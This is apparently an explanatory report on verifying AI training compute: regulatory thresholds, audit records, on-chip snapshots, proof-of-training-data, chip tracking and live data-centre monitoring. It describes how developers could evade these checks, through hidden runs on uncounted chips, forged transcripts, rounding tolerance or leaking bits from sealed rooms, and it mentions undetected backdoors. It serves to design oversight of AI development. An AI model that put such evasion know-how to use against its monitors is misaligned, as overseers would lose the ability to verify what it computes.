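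Repeated calculation explains some innocent discrepancies. To save memory, a chip can throw away intermediate results during the forward pass and compute them again when it needs them. If it does this throughout, it performs about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, so a total from the chips' own counters is a third higher than the EU's count. A verifier who didn't know this might wrongly suspect an honest developer of misreporting.

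Casper and colleagues would also let developers exclude models and data that others have published for free. Regulators could still count anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the project began, so that a company couldn't publish a half-finished model and then exempt it. Developers could also exclude work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, because counting such work would discourage it. They would have to justify this exclusion in writing, since much safety work also makes a model more useful.

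Training after release also counts. In the EU, anything the developer later does to a model is treated as part of the same model, and California and New York also include later modifications. If the developer of the 6.0 × 10²⁵ model gives it two further rounds of training at 2.5 × 10²⁵ each, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶, and a model that was outside the state laws at release is now covered. Companies that modify somebody else's model face a different test. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission treats such a company as the model's provider once its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which would be 2.0 × 10²⁵ here. If the company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of 10²⁵, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is one-sixth of the limit it would have if it knew the figure.

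The strict count closes more loopholes, but the EU's narrower count is easier to check because most of it corresponds to logs of particular training runs. Casper and colleagues admit that nobody can say exactly how much of a company's basic research belongs to each model. Their most practical proposal is therefore an auditable, itemised report, with a separate line for every activity and a reason for every estimate and exclusion. A verifier can then calculate the total under both the EU's rules and the stricter ones, and see whether the choice of rules changes the result.

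### Which records to ask for

The records below would let a verifier rebuild the developer's figure. The middle column gives the values for the 90-day run.

| Record | What it should show | Sign of a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| Weights file and model description | 400 billion active parameters | The file does not fit the description |
| Log of the data fed to the model | 25 trillion tokens | The count includes repeated data only once |
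| Schedule of computing jobs | 20,000 chips for 90 days | Long unexplained jobs on the same chips just before or after |
| Speed log | About 3.2 million tokens a second | Speed multiplied by time does not give the token count |
| Invoices or internal charges for chip time | About 43 million chip-hours | The developer paid for far more hours than the listed jobs used |
| Saved versions of the weights, with dates | Gradual improvement from a random start | The first version is already capable |
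| Reinforcement learning and synthetic data logs | All generated tokens | Only the tokens kept for training appear |
| List of exclusions | A figure and a reason for each | A large entry called "research" or "safety" with no details |

It is easy to overlook repeated data when estimating training compute. In an annex to its guidelines, the European Commission estimates the compute of eight unnamed models. The developer of one trained it on a data set of 61 billion tokens but went through the data 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens. An estimate based on the size of the data set alone would have been too low by a factor of 164.

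If the first version of the model is already capable, the developer started from an existing model. That is legitimate, but the developer must say which model it was and how much compute went into it. If the records still leave the total in doubt, the model's abilities may help the verifier judge it. A model that performs much better than others with the same reported compute may have had a better training method, or it may have relied on a teacher model or an earlier run that the developer did not mention. The verifier can't tell which from the score alone, but has good reason to ask the developer.

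Invoices are useful because someone outside the training team usually produces them. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 90 days on 20,000 chips would cost about $86 million and 120 days about $115 million, a difference an accountant would notice without knowing anything about AI. Casper and colleagues want laws to have separate thresholds for cost and compute, partly because it is harder for a developer to keep both low at once. A developer can keep compute low by paying people to write its training data, or keep costs low by having machines write it.

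These checks depend on the developer still having the records. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but this doesn't cover job schedules or speed logs, which nobody publishes. Before training begins, the verifier should settle how long the developer will keep those records, and it should hash them as the run proceeds.

### How far to trust outside estimates

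When a developer reports nothing, outsiders can still estimate training compute by putting their own guesses into the formulas. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes such estimates for many models. The accuracy of these estimates is hard to measure because companies with closed models tend to keep the true figures secret.

The errors multiply, so if an outsider knows a model's parameter count to within a factor of 2 and its token count to within a factor of 1.5, the compute estimate could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. For a model that really took 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimate could be anywhere from 2.0 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶. The whole range is above the EU threshold, but it includes 10²⁶, so the outsider cannot tell from the estimate whether the state laws apply.

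Estimates based on published hardware records can still be wrong. For one language model with a billion parameters, the European Commission took 370,000 chip-hours from the developer's documentation, assumed 50% utilisation and arrived at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The annex gives no token count for this model, but by the first formula, it would have had to train on about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute. That is three times the largest count for any other model in the annex, so something is probably wrong with the assumptions. The chips may have run far below 50% utilisation, or spent much of their time on other work, such as running a teacher model. If the model trained on 36 trillion tokens, like the two largest cases in the annex, the true figure is 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP. If it trained on fewer than about 17 trillion, like three others, the figure falls below 10²³ FLOP, which the Commission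 uses as a guide to whether a model is "general-purpose" and therefore subject to the Act's basic duties.

The Commission used these estimates only to help choose that 10²³ figure, and its conclusion doesn't depend on any one model. A regulator acting against a particular company would need better evidence. An outside estimate is good enough for deciding whom to ask for records, and sometimes for showing that a model is nowhere near a threshold.

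### Is compute the right trigger?

Even a correct compute figure may reveal little about how dangerous a model is. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues argue for using it anyway. More training compute generally means a more capable model. Developers can estimate the amount before training, and others can verify it afterwards. Compute is also expensive, so a threshold spares universities and small companies. They do not claim that compute measures risk. They want a threshold to determine which models get a closer look, with a procedure for updating the number.

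Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at the firm Cravath, argue that as training methods improve, compute thresholds miss more capable models. Distillation and mixtures of experts give similar abilities with fewer operations. They also point to Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. For models of equal size, that means less than a sixth of the compute. One comparison does not establish a general rate of progress, but even a modest rate soon matters. If developers halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2026 will take 1.25 × 10²⁵ at the start of 2029, and a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ will miss it. McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below 10²⁶ suggests that the threshold has already begun to miss capable models.

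In Europe, by contrast, France and Germany wanted a threshold above 10²⁵ to ease the burden on their companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The Commission can change the threshold by itself but had not committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Chips get cheaper and budgets grow, so more developers reach any fixed threshold each year, including some whose models are no longer near the frontier. Meanwhile, efficiency gains let some very capable models stay under it.

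Raising or lowering the compute threshold can fix only one of these problems. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would cover models above 10²⁵ FLOP, but only from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. The low compute threshold covers efficient models, and the financial test exempts small firms. The weakness is that a small company with a very capable model would be exempt however much compute it used.

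The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations only creates a presumption that a model is among the most advanced. A developer above it can argue otherwise, but has to prove its case, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. Promising good safeguards doesn't help, because the decision depends on what the model can do. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This covers a student model distilled from a teacher that took much more compute to train, provided that someone notices it.

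The efficiency objection shows that compute can't set an upper limit on how dangerous a model is, but it is much weaker against using compute to decide when to start asking questions. Compute also avoids Kaplan's main objection to pretraining loss, since all three laws include reinforcement learning in the total. A low threshold with a short form would take an honest developer little work, since its engineers need most of the figures anyway. California's review, due within weeks, could fill the remaining gap by recommending that developers report their training compute.

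## Inspecting chips and training records after the fact

None of the reporting rules would reveal a training run that the developer left out of its files. To find one, a verifier needs other evidence, and the chips are the obvious place to look because a large run occupies thousands of them for weeks or months. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a 2022 language model, describes a system in which chips keep a record that an inspector can read long after the run ends. Nobody has built the whole system, but later proposals borrow heavily from it.

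### Shavit's design

Developers split a large model across many chips, so each chip holds part of the weights in its memory. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (low-level software that the manufacturer must approve) halts the chip at random moments, copies that part of the weights to the owner's storage and computes its hash. The firmware stores the hash on the chip where only it can write, or sends the hash to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load other weights just before each snapshot.

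The developer also keeps a training transcript for every run. It contains the settings, the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the developer has to produce the transcript of a run that would have led to those weights. Small runs need transcripts too, since one fragment of the weights doesn't show how large the run was. A developer might try to pass off one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would therefore require every run to start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate from a short number, called a seed.

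Transcripts contain trade secrets, so both sides examine them on a "trusted cluster", a group of chips with no connection to the outside world. The developer loads the transcript, and the cluster confirms that it matches the hashes handed over earlier. The cluster then repeats parts of the training and outputs only two results to the verifier: whether the transcript passed and whether the run followed the rules.

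The inspectors choose chips at random and either visit them or have the owner send them to a neutral site. They check that each serial number matches the one they asked for, which also shows that the owner hasn't secretly sold the chip. Then they read the stored hashes and look for tampering. Shavit assumes that a government with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security, but expects most such attacks to leave visible damage. The inspectors need to catch only one of the chips used in a hidden training run to expose it.

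These inspections depend on knowing which chips exist. Governments would track each chip from the factory to its buyer and keep a directory of owners, so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips and train models on them.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a fraction v of a set of records is bad, and an inspector checks n of them at random. Each check misses with probability 1 − v, so the probability of finding at least one bad record is

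P = 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ

If one record in 100 is bad, 100 random checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one bad record. It takes 230 checks to reach 90% and 459 to reach 99%. These numbers are the same for 100,000 records as for ten million, as long as the same fraction is bad. This assumes that an inspector who sees a bad record will recognise it.

Shavit's Equation 1 applies the same idea to chips, some of which may have taken part in a hidden run without saving a snapshot:

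s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ ÷ T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | To be calculated |
| p | Desired probability of catching the run | 90% |
| H | Size of run to catch | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| a | Operations one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ (an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip) |
| T | Length of the run | 365 days |
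| C | Chips the owner has | 100,000 |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tₘ | Length of a monitoring period | 30 days |

The run needs at least H ÷ (a × T) chips to finish in time, which here is 3,171, or 3.2% of the owner's stock. If these chips each save a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of them will save at least one within 30 days. Each inspection therefore has a 3.0% chance of finding evidence. By the simple rule, about 75 inspections a year give a 90% chance of catching the run, and 151 give 99%. The last factor in the formula converts the yearly total to a 30-day rate, which is about six chips for the 90% case.

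A verifier may want to catch a forbidden training run before the model is finished. To catch it at a tenth of its full size, the verifier sets H to 10²⁵, which raises the number of chips to inspect from 75 a year to about 763. Inspectors have to check about ten times as many chips because the run has used only a tenth of the chip time and left a tenth of the evidence. The extra work is manageable for one company, since Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year.

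However, the guarantee starts later than these figures suggest. If the limit, H, is 10²⁶ FLOP, only snapshots from beyond the first 10²⁶ are incriminating, because the developer could have stopped there. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs of at least twice H, and the year in the example is when the run does its second 10²⁶ FLOP. If H is 10²⁵, the guarantee covers only runs of at least 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

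Shavit also assumes that a cheating developer uses every chip at full capacity. At the more realistic 40% utilisation, the run would need about 7,900 chips, and 30 inspections a year would be enough. The assumption about arithmetic underestimates the inspectors' work, because a developer training with 8-bit numbers could use about half as many chips, which would double that work.

Changing the length of the run doesn't help the developer avoid detection much. If it uses fewer chips for longer, inspectors are less likely to pick one of them in a given month, but they have more months to try. Shavit calculates that even a run 100 times longer would lower the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time never lowers the chance, because the same total number of snapshots is spread over more chips.

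Several owners could each contribute a few chips to a joint training run, a particular worry when a government can order its companies to take part. The verifier then has to treat all the owners as a single owner. Shavit gives an example with ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. To have a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end, the verifier would need about 232,000 inspections a year, which would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

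### Can a developer fake a transcript?

The inspections are pointless if the developer can invent a transcript to fit any hash. Repeating the whole training run would test the transcript, but it would take as much computation as the original. Even if the developer recorded the run honestly, repeating it would produce slightly different weights because of small variations in the hardware's calculations.

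Researchers introduced proof-of-learning in 2021 to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The trainer hands over the model's checkpoints and the data used between them. To save compute, the verifier picks only a few segments between checkpoints and repeats the training steps from the start of each. A segment passes if the result is close enough to the next checkpoint. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that proofs could be forged in early versions of the test.

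Detecting hidden training runs also requires a stricter test than settling ownership disputes. Proof-of-learning only had to stop forgers who would spend less than the original training cost. A developer hiding a forbidden model can base a forgery on the real transcript, and might be willing to spend twice that amount. Shavit calls the stronger requirement "proof-of-training-transcript" and leaves it as an open problem.

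Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) address part of this problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They define proof-of-training-data as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. Their version re-runs segments of training and adds two safeguards.

One method ties the training run to its data in advance. The developer hashes the whole data set and uses the hash to set the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data changes the entire order. A forger can't choose data to steer the weights towards a convenient result, because the order isn't known until the data is fixed.

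The other uses a habit of language models. Just after training on a passage, a model predicts it unusually well, and the advantage then fades. The test measures this as

memorisation = average loss on text the model has not seen − loss on the passage

If a developer reports its data truthfully, memorisation of each batch should peak at the next checkpoint. Made-up checkpoints don't show this pattern. The verifier can test just 1% of the data, and Choi and colleagues estimate that both safeguards together use 1.3% of the training compute. For the 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP run in the previous section, that would be 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than was used to train Chinchilla.

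Choi and colleagues tried the tests on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and on published checkpoints of the Pythia models, with up to a billion. The memorisation test consistently detected when a developer had skipped some of the data it claimed to have used, even as little as 5% of a segment. It could not detect extra data, because a verifier can't test a passage it doesn't know about. But when the researchers secretly added a 5% share of computer code to one of GPT-2's 18 segments, the weights moved suspiciously far in that segment, and re-running the segment exposed the addition.

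Clues like that are useful because re-running segments at random takes a lot of compute. If ten of a transcript's 1,000 equal segments are false, the verifier has to re-run about 200 of them, a fifth of the whole training run, to have a 90% chance of finding a false one. Inspecting 200 out of 100,000 chips is trivial by comparison.

The method misses modest amounts of data added to only a few segments, so it can't yet rule out a planted backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour). It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data, because nobody can hash that data beforehand. This gap is bigger than it was in 2023, since Kaplan's figures suggest that OpenAI's models now gain much of their ability from reinforcement learning.

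### Chips that nobody has counted

The formula's guarantee covers only the chips in the directory. In the worked example, moving half of the hidden run onto uncounted chips would raise the number of inspections required from 75 a year to about 152, and moving nine-tenths would raise it to 763. If the developer moves the whole run, no number of inspections of the listed chips will detect it.

New chips are fairly easy to count. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Shavit proposes that monitors record chips at the factory and track them through cutting and packaging to the buyer, with the last holder held responsible for any that go missing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also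 prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because a developer can spread one training run over many sites.

Chips already sold are harder to account for. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But Epoch draws on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press, as it explains in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, so its data can't replace a list of serial numbers. Using Epoch's figures, Koopmanschap and Barten find that researchers can trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. They expect further work to account for much of the rest, leaving about a million chips untraced.

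Many of the million uncounted chips probably belong to small firms that nobody has asked, rather than to anyone hiding them. But a year-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 7,900 H100s at 40% utilisation, less than 1% of the uncounted chips. A site with that many H100s would draw about 8 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. In the one study they rely on, a program that searched satellite images found every site above that size and missed every one below it. Satellites might therefore overlook a building that housed the whole run, even if nobody tried to disguise it.

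Larger runs are harder to hide. At 10²⁷ FLOP the same calculation gives 79,000 chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that concealing 100,000 would be difficult, though not impossible. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that a violator with a small secret cluster would still want to use monitored clusters for its biggest training runs. Chip counting therefore protects much better against the largest runs than against those just above today's legal thresholds. It would give very little protection at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which about 80 H100s could exceed in a year.

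Smuggling cases have already shown that sales records can be wrong about where chips end up. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send restricted Nvidia chips to China. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion of servers, and that at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that is nearly 13,000 chips, thousands more than the 10²⁶ run needs. The FBI said the defendants had set up fake equipment to pass audits. Counting boxes would not have exposed this, but checking the serial numbers of randomly chosen chips might have. In a separate case, Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a technology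 company's owner over servers worth more than $300 million.

AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit saw no simple way for firmware to distinguish this work from training, so some chips would have to be legally exempt from taking snapshots. If the owner of 100,000 chips could exempt 10% of them, the entire hidden run would fit on the exempt chips. Many older chips also lack the security features needed for trustworthy logging. Inspectors can count these chips but can't determine from them what they were used for in the past.

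### What exists in 2026

Researchers have made the most progress on training records. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the most complete system, which was designed to help scientists trust one another's results. It stores a compact fingerprint of the weights at every training step, links the records so that later changes can be detected, and replays randomly chosen steps. On models of 100 million to two billion parameters, it added at most 19% to the training time. If that held for the 90-day run in the previous section, the run would take up to 17 days longer. Shavit expected developers to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. The practical version of the system also assumes that the trainer can't tamper with disguised software on its own machines, which is more plausible for a university lab than for a state.

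Three other systems address specific problems. Checkpoints can take up terabytes each, and a developer must keep any that an inspector might still ask for. *SciCheck* (2026) has the trainer commit to its checkpoints after each pass through the data, then uses a random number generated after the commitment to pick the segments to check. The trainer keeps only those segments. *OVIG* (2026) is for customers who pay someone else to train a model. A committee replays random parts of the run, and the provider gets paid only if all of them pass. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) deals with secrecy by repeating small blocks of the computation inside a sealed area of a processor. All four systems check declared training runs and would not detect undeclared ones.

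Shavit's design needs logging on the chips for that, and this logging is much less developed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware methods and puts on-chip metering and proof-of-training among the least mature. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, plus another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. On that estimate, if work began now, enough chips would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

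The trusted cluster doesn't exist yet either. Baker and colleagues list it among the unsolved problems, along with tests to catch data and code designed to evade a partial re-run, and ways to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. Scher and Thiergart say mutually trusted computing infrastructure would be hard to achieve, and think most of the methods they survey need years of research. They make an exception for basic physical inspection. If governments agreed to it, inspectors could start counting chips immediately and install cameras to make sure none leave.

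A verifier who needed an answer this winter could combine the chip count with hashed training transcripts and re-run a sample of segments under supervision to check whether the declared jobs leave enough chip time for a forbidden run. Without snapshots, inspecting a chip confirms only that it exists and is where it should be. The verifier must still take the owner's word for what it computed last year, unless someone was monitoring the data centre at the time. The 2025 draft agreement requires owners to switch off chips whose use can't be verified well enough, and inspectors to keep checking that those chips stay off.

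## Monitoring a data centre while it runs

Monitoring collects evidence while the chips are working, so the verifier does not have to reconstruct it later. The data centre's traffic includes the developer's weights and customers' documents, so an owner is unlikely to accept monitoring by a rival unless the only information that leaves the building is an answer both sides have agreed to release.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), published in July, describes a complete system for this. Naci Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, calls the paper a working draft. Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which the prover is a government colluding with all its companies and the verifier is a rival government hoping to steal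 the prover's weights. Total FLOP doesn't show which model ran or what it was for, so Cankaya also wants evidence that identifies every forward pass. A treaty could then, for instance, allow only approved models or forbid their use in covert influence campaigns.

### One request through the MIRI design

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The request travels along an optical fibre into a unit of a few hundred AI chips, and the summary comes back the same way. A network tap on the fibre copies the traffic without interrupting it. The tap receives the request as bytes mixed with other customers' requests, file transfers and engineers' commands. It cuts this unsorted stream into groups of packets, computes a hash of each group and sends out only the hashes.

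A splitter duplicates the tap's outgoing signal, so the prover and the verifier receive and store identical hashes. The tap sends no timestamps, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry hidden information. Each side records when the hashes arrive. The prover also computes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The prover keeps that traffic and writes a manifest listing which hashes belong to which request or file.

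Most requests are not checked any further. But some weeks later the verifier challenges a random sample of hashes, including the one for the contract request. The challenge goes through a one-way link into a sealed room inside the prover's data centre. The prover loads the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the technical details needed to repeat the calculation.

The room holds at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster separately reassembles the request and the summary, checks them against the hashes, reruns the declared model and compares the results. It then checks whether the model was on the approved list and whether the use was allowed. Deciding whether a text shows a forbidden use takes judgement, so Cankaya expects AI "inspector agents" to do some of this work.

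The clusters compare verdicts before any output leaves the room. If they agree that the request was in order, the verifier gets back only the hashes it asked about, which it already had. If they agree on a violation, the output can identify the suspicious data by its hashes. Either way, the verifier does not see the contract or the weights.

A prover that cannot produce traffic matching a hash fails the challenge outright. If the repeated calculation gives a different result, the prover may have made a false declaration or the equipment may be faulty, and the two sides have to investigate. If the clusters' results differ, nothing leaves the room. A machine could be rigged to cause such faults and leak information one bit at a time, so the parties need to agree beforehand how many faults they will tolerate.

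Checking a random sample of the records keeps the work manageable. If 3,000 sampled records all pass, the arithmetic in the previous section gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of all the records are false.

### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

Cankaya advises the field to put very little effort into designing a chip that both governments trust to monitor a data centre. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which adds no parts and is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips.

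In the MIRI design, each side instead trusts its own equipment and checks the output of the other's. The verifier relies on the tap, but the prover fears that it will leak secrets. The splitter gives the prover a copy of every bit the verifier receives, so the prover can recompute it. The tap could still hide a signal in the timing or colour of the light, so the prover's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and sends it on as fresh light. The prover could change the hashes during this step, so another splitter returns the fresh light to the verifier's tap, which compares it with what it sent.

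The only parts both sides have to trust are passive ones, such as the splitters and one-way links. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

Repeating an AI calculation in the sealed room takes fast chips, which are too complicated to secure. A small, simple computer therefore holds the prover's claimed result and passes only the inputs to the fast chips, so a sabotaged chip can't fake a match to a result it has never received.

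Nuclear inspectors have used a similar arrangement. A system called CIVET analysed radiation readings from warheads on simple hardware that both sides could examine, and gave the inspectors only a yes or no. The AI version has to handle far more complicated calculations, and its cross-checks fail if the clusters share a flaw, so the clusters need different suppliers, hardware and software. Guards and cameras also have to watch the cabling and everyone who enters, because the monitoring doesn't work if somebody can run a cable around the tap.

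Capturing evidence is separate from judging it because the two jobs need different kinds of machine. A tap works all day at full network speed beside the prover's secrets, so it should be as simple as possible and have no software to attack. Judging whether a model's output broke a rule takes complicated programs that change whenever the rules do. In the MIRI design, these programs check only a small sample, don't have to be fast, and run in a room that may need only three racks. The verifier can also recheck old records later with better software, so a cheat would have to fool checks that haven't been written yet.

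The boundary is easiest to draw around chips that are serving customers. Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates from Google's late-2025 figures that about 20 kilobytes of text a second flow into a rack equivalent to 100 H100s. The fast cables between racks can carry about 400 gigabytes a second, 20 million times as much. Training uses those cables heavily, so to monitor it the verifier has to put the whole training cluster inside one boundary or tap the cables as well.

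### When the same calculation gives a different answer

AI models often give slightly different results when the same calculation is repeated, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order in which they are added. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, each 0.4 is rounded away and the answer is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests it handles together). *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that ran one prompt through the same model 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and got 80 different answers.

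A verifier must accept small differences to avoid accusing honest provers, but a dishonest prover can use that tolerance to cheat. Researchers have tried to make the additions happen in a fixed order, to measure how much honest results differ, and to record enough detail to reproduce the rounding.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes software that makes different kinds of chip perform additions in the same order, so two computers that do the work correctly get identical results. When two results differ, a referee compares hashes of the saved states to find the first training step where the computers differ, and then the first operation within that step. The referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

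Arun and colleagues report no error rate, because the method is designed to always pick an honest computer's result if there is one. They measured the slowdown instead. On Nvidia A100 chips, a Llama model with a billion parameters took 58% longer to answer and 67% longer to train. With eight billion parameters, answering took 98% longer and fine-tuning 126% longer. A data centre slowed that much would do about half as much work, which few owners would accept. The software also works only on single chips and with 32-bit numbers, whereas developers spread large models over many chips and use numbers with fewer bits.

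DiFR leaves the owner's software alone and measures the differences. To choose the next token, a language model gives every candidate a score. The software then adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. A verifier that uses the same random seed adds the same random numbers, so it should nearly always pick the same token. When it doesn't, it calculates

gap = total for the verifier's token − total for the reported token

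where each total is the score plus the temperature (a setting for how much randomness to allow) times the random number. If the verifier's totals are 5.02 for "cat" and 5.01 for "dog" and the prover reported "dog", the gap is 0.01 and rounding could easily explain it. A gap of 3 would be much more suspicious. Over 98% of tokens match exactly, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They scored detection with false alarms held to 1%, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When a provider had secretly compressed the model's weights to 4-bit numbers to save money, 300 tokens were enough for a score above 0.999. Compressing the model's working memory to 8-bit numbers was harder to detect and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A variant that compares compressed activations needs only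 two tokens to detect the 4-bit weights, but it requires the provider to record extra data and can't show that the provider chose the tokens honestly.

Mixed hardware weakens the test. When the honest examples came from both A100 and H200 chips, the standard score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 in the 30-billion-parameter model. On matching hardware, a few thousand tokens were enough. A 1% false alarm rate is also high for a treaty, since a verifier who tested 1,000 batches a day would get about ten false alarms from an honest data centre.

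In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) argues that the verifier needn't tolerate any difference in results. Ordinary, unmodified software gave results identical to the last bit as long as the type of chip, the software versions, the exact weights, the way the model was divided among chips and the batch size stayed the same. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the owner has to log one extra whole number per forward pass. The exceptions were some compressed models, whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Switching to different software solved the problem for one of these models.

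Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the exact results of four types of Nvidia chip, including rounding, so the sealed room would not need the same chips as the data centre. So far the program has reproduced a full forward pass of a model with four billion parameters, and Cankaya has not yet tried to make it fast. If the method works on the largest models, it will be much better for a treaty than a statistical test, because rounding could no longer explain a mismatch.

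### Other ways to watch the chips

The table compares recomputation with the alternatives.

| Method | What it can prove | Maturity | Time to install |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps and recomputation | Declared work produced the recorded traffic | Parts exist; pilots under way | Disputed: months to years |
| Confidential computing | The expected code and model are running | In use at limited scale | Short on chips that support it; others need replacing |
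| Zero-knowledge proofs | A committed model gave this output, without showing the weights | Shown on models of up to 13 billion parameters | No sealed room to build, but proofs are still slow |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how much computing took place, and perhaps of what kind | Early experiments | Can be added to existing sites once the sensors are ready |
| Memory wipes | No undeclared model was left in memory at the time | Early experiments | Possibly more than a year |
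| All six layers of the 2025 framework | Declared work is genuine and nobody is hiding large-scale work | Human layers ready; technical layers still open to evasion | Human layers first |

Confidential computing is the most developed method. A chip in this mode encrypts the data it is processing and issues a signed statement of the code and model it has loaded. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that the user has to trust the chip's maker and its handling of the keys, and that the chip has little protection against a skilled attacker with physical access. Current versions are also unsuitable for running the largest models at scale. Confidential computing may be enough for a company that wants to show an auditor which model it is serving. But a government is unlikely to rely for its security on a chip made by a rival country's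 industry, which is why Cankaya does not rely on confidential computing.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. It could replace the sealed room, and the verifier's equipment would never handle the prover's data, but these proofs are slow to produce. One system took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model, so one chip can produce about 108 proofs a day.

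Cankaya calculates that zero-knowledge proofs can still be useful if they check only a sample of requests. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, 100 chips devoted to proofs could check about 11,000 requests a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips for the same result, if the trend in small models continues. But the fleet would answer 17 billion requests a day, and 0.028% of that is nearly five million. That gap could be acceptable for a limit on training, but not for a ban on helping anyone to build a weapon. Zero-knowledge proofs also work with whole numbers and don't yet reproduce a chip's rounding, so the outputs they check can differ slightly from the real ones.

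Power meters reveal much less, and part of their appeal is that a coarse measurement gives away few commercial secrets. A verifier can compare the energy a site used with the energy its declared work should have needed, but the comparison is hard to make accurate. One pilot aims to estimate computing from power to within 10%. In the previous section's example, a year-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP took up about 8% of the capacity of a site with 100,000 H100s at realistic utilisation, so it could fall within that margin of error.

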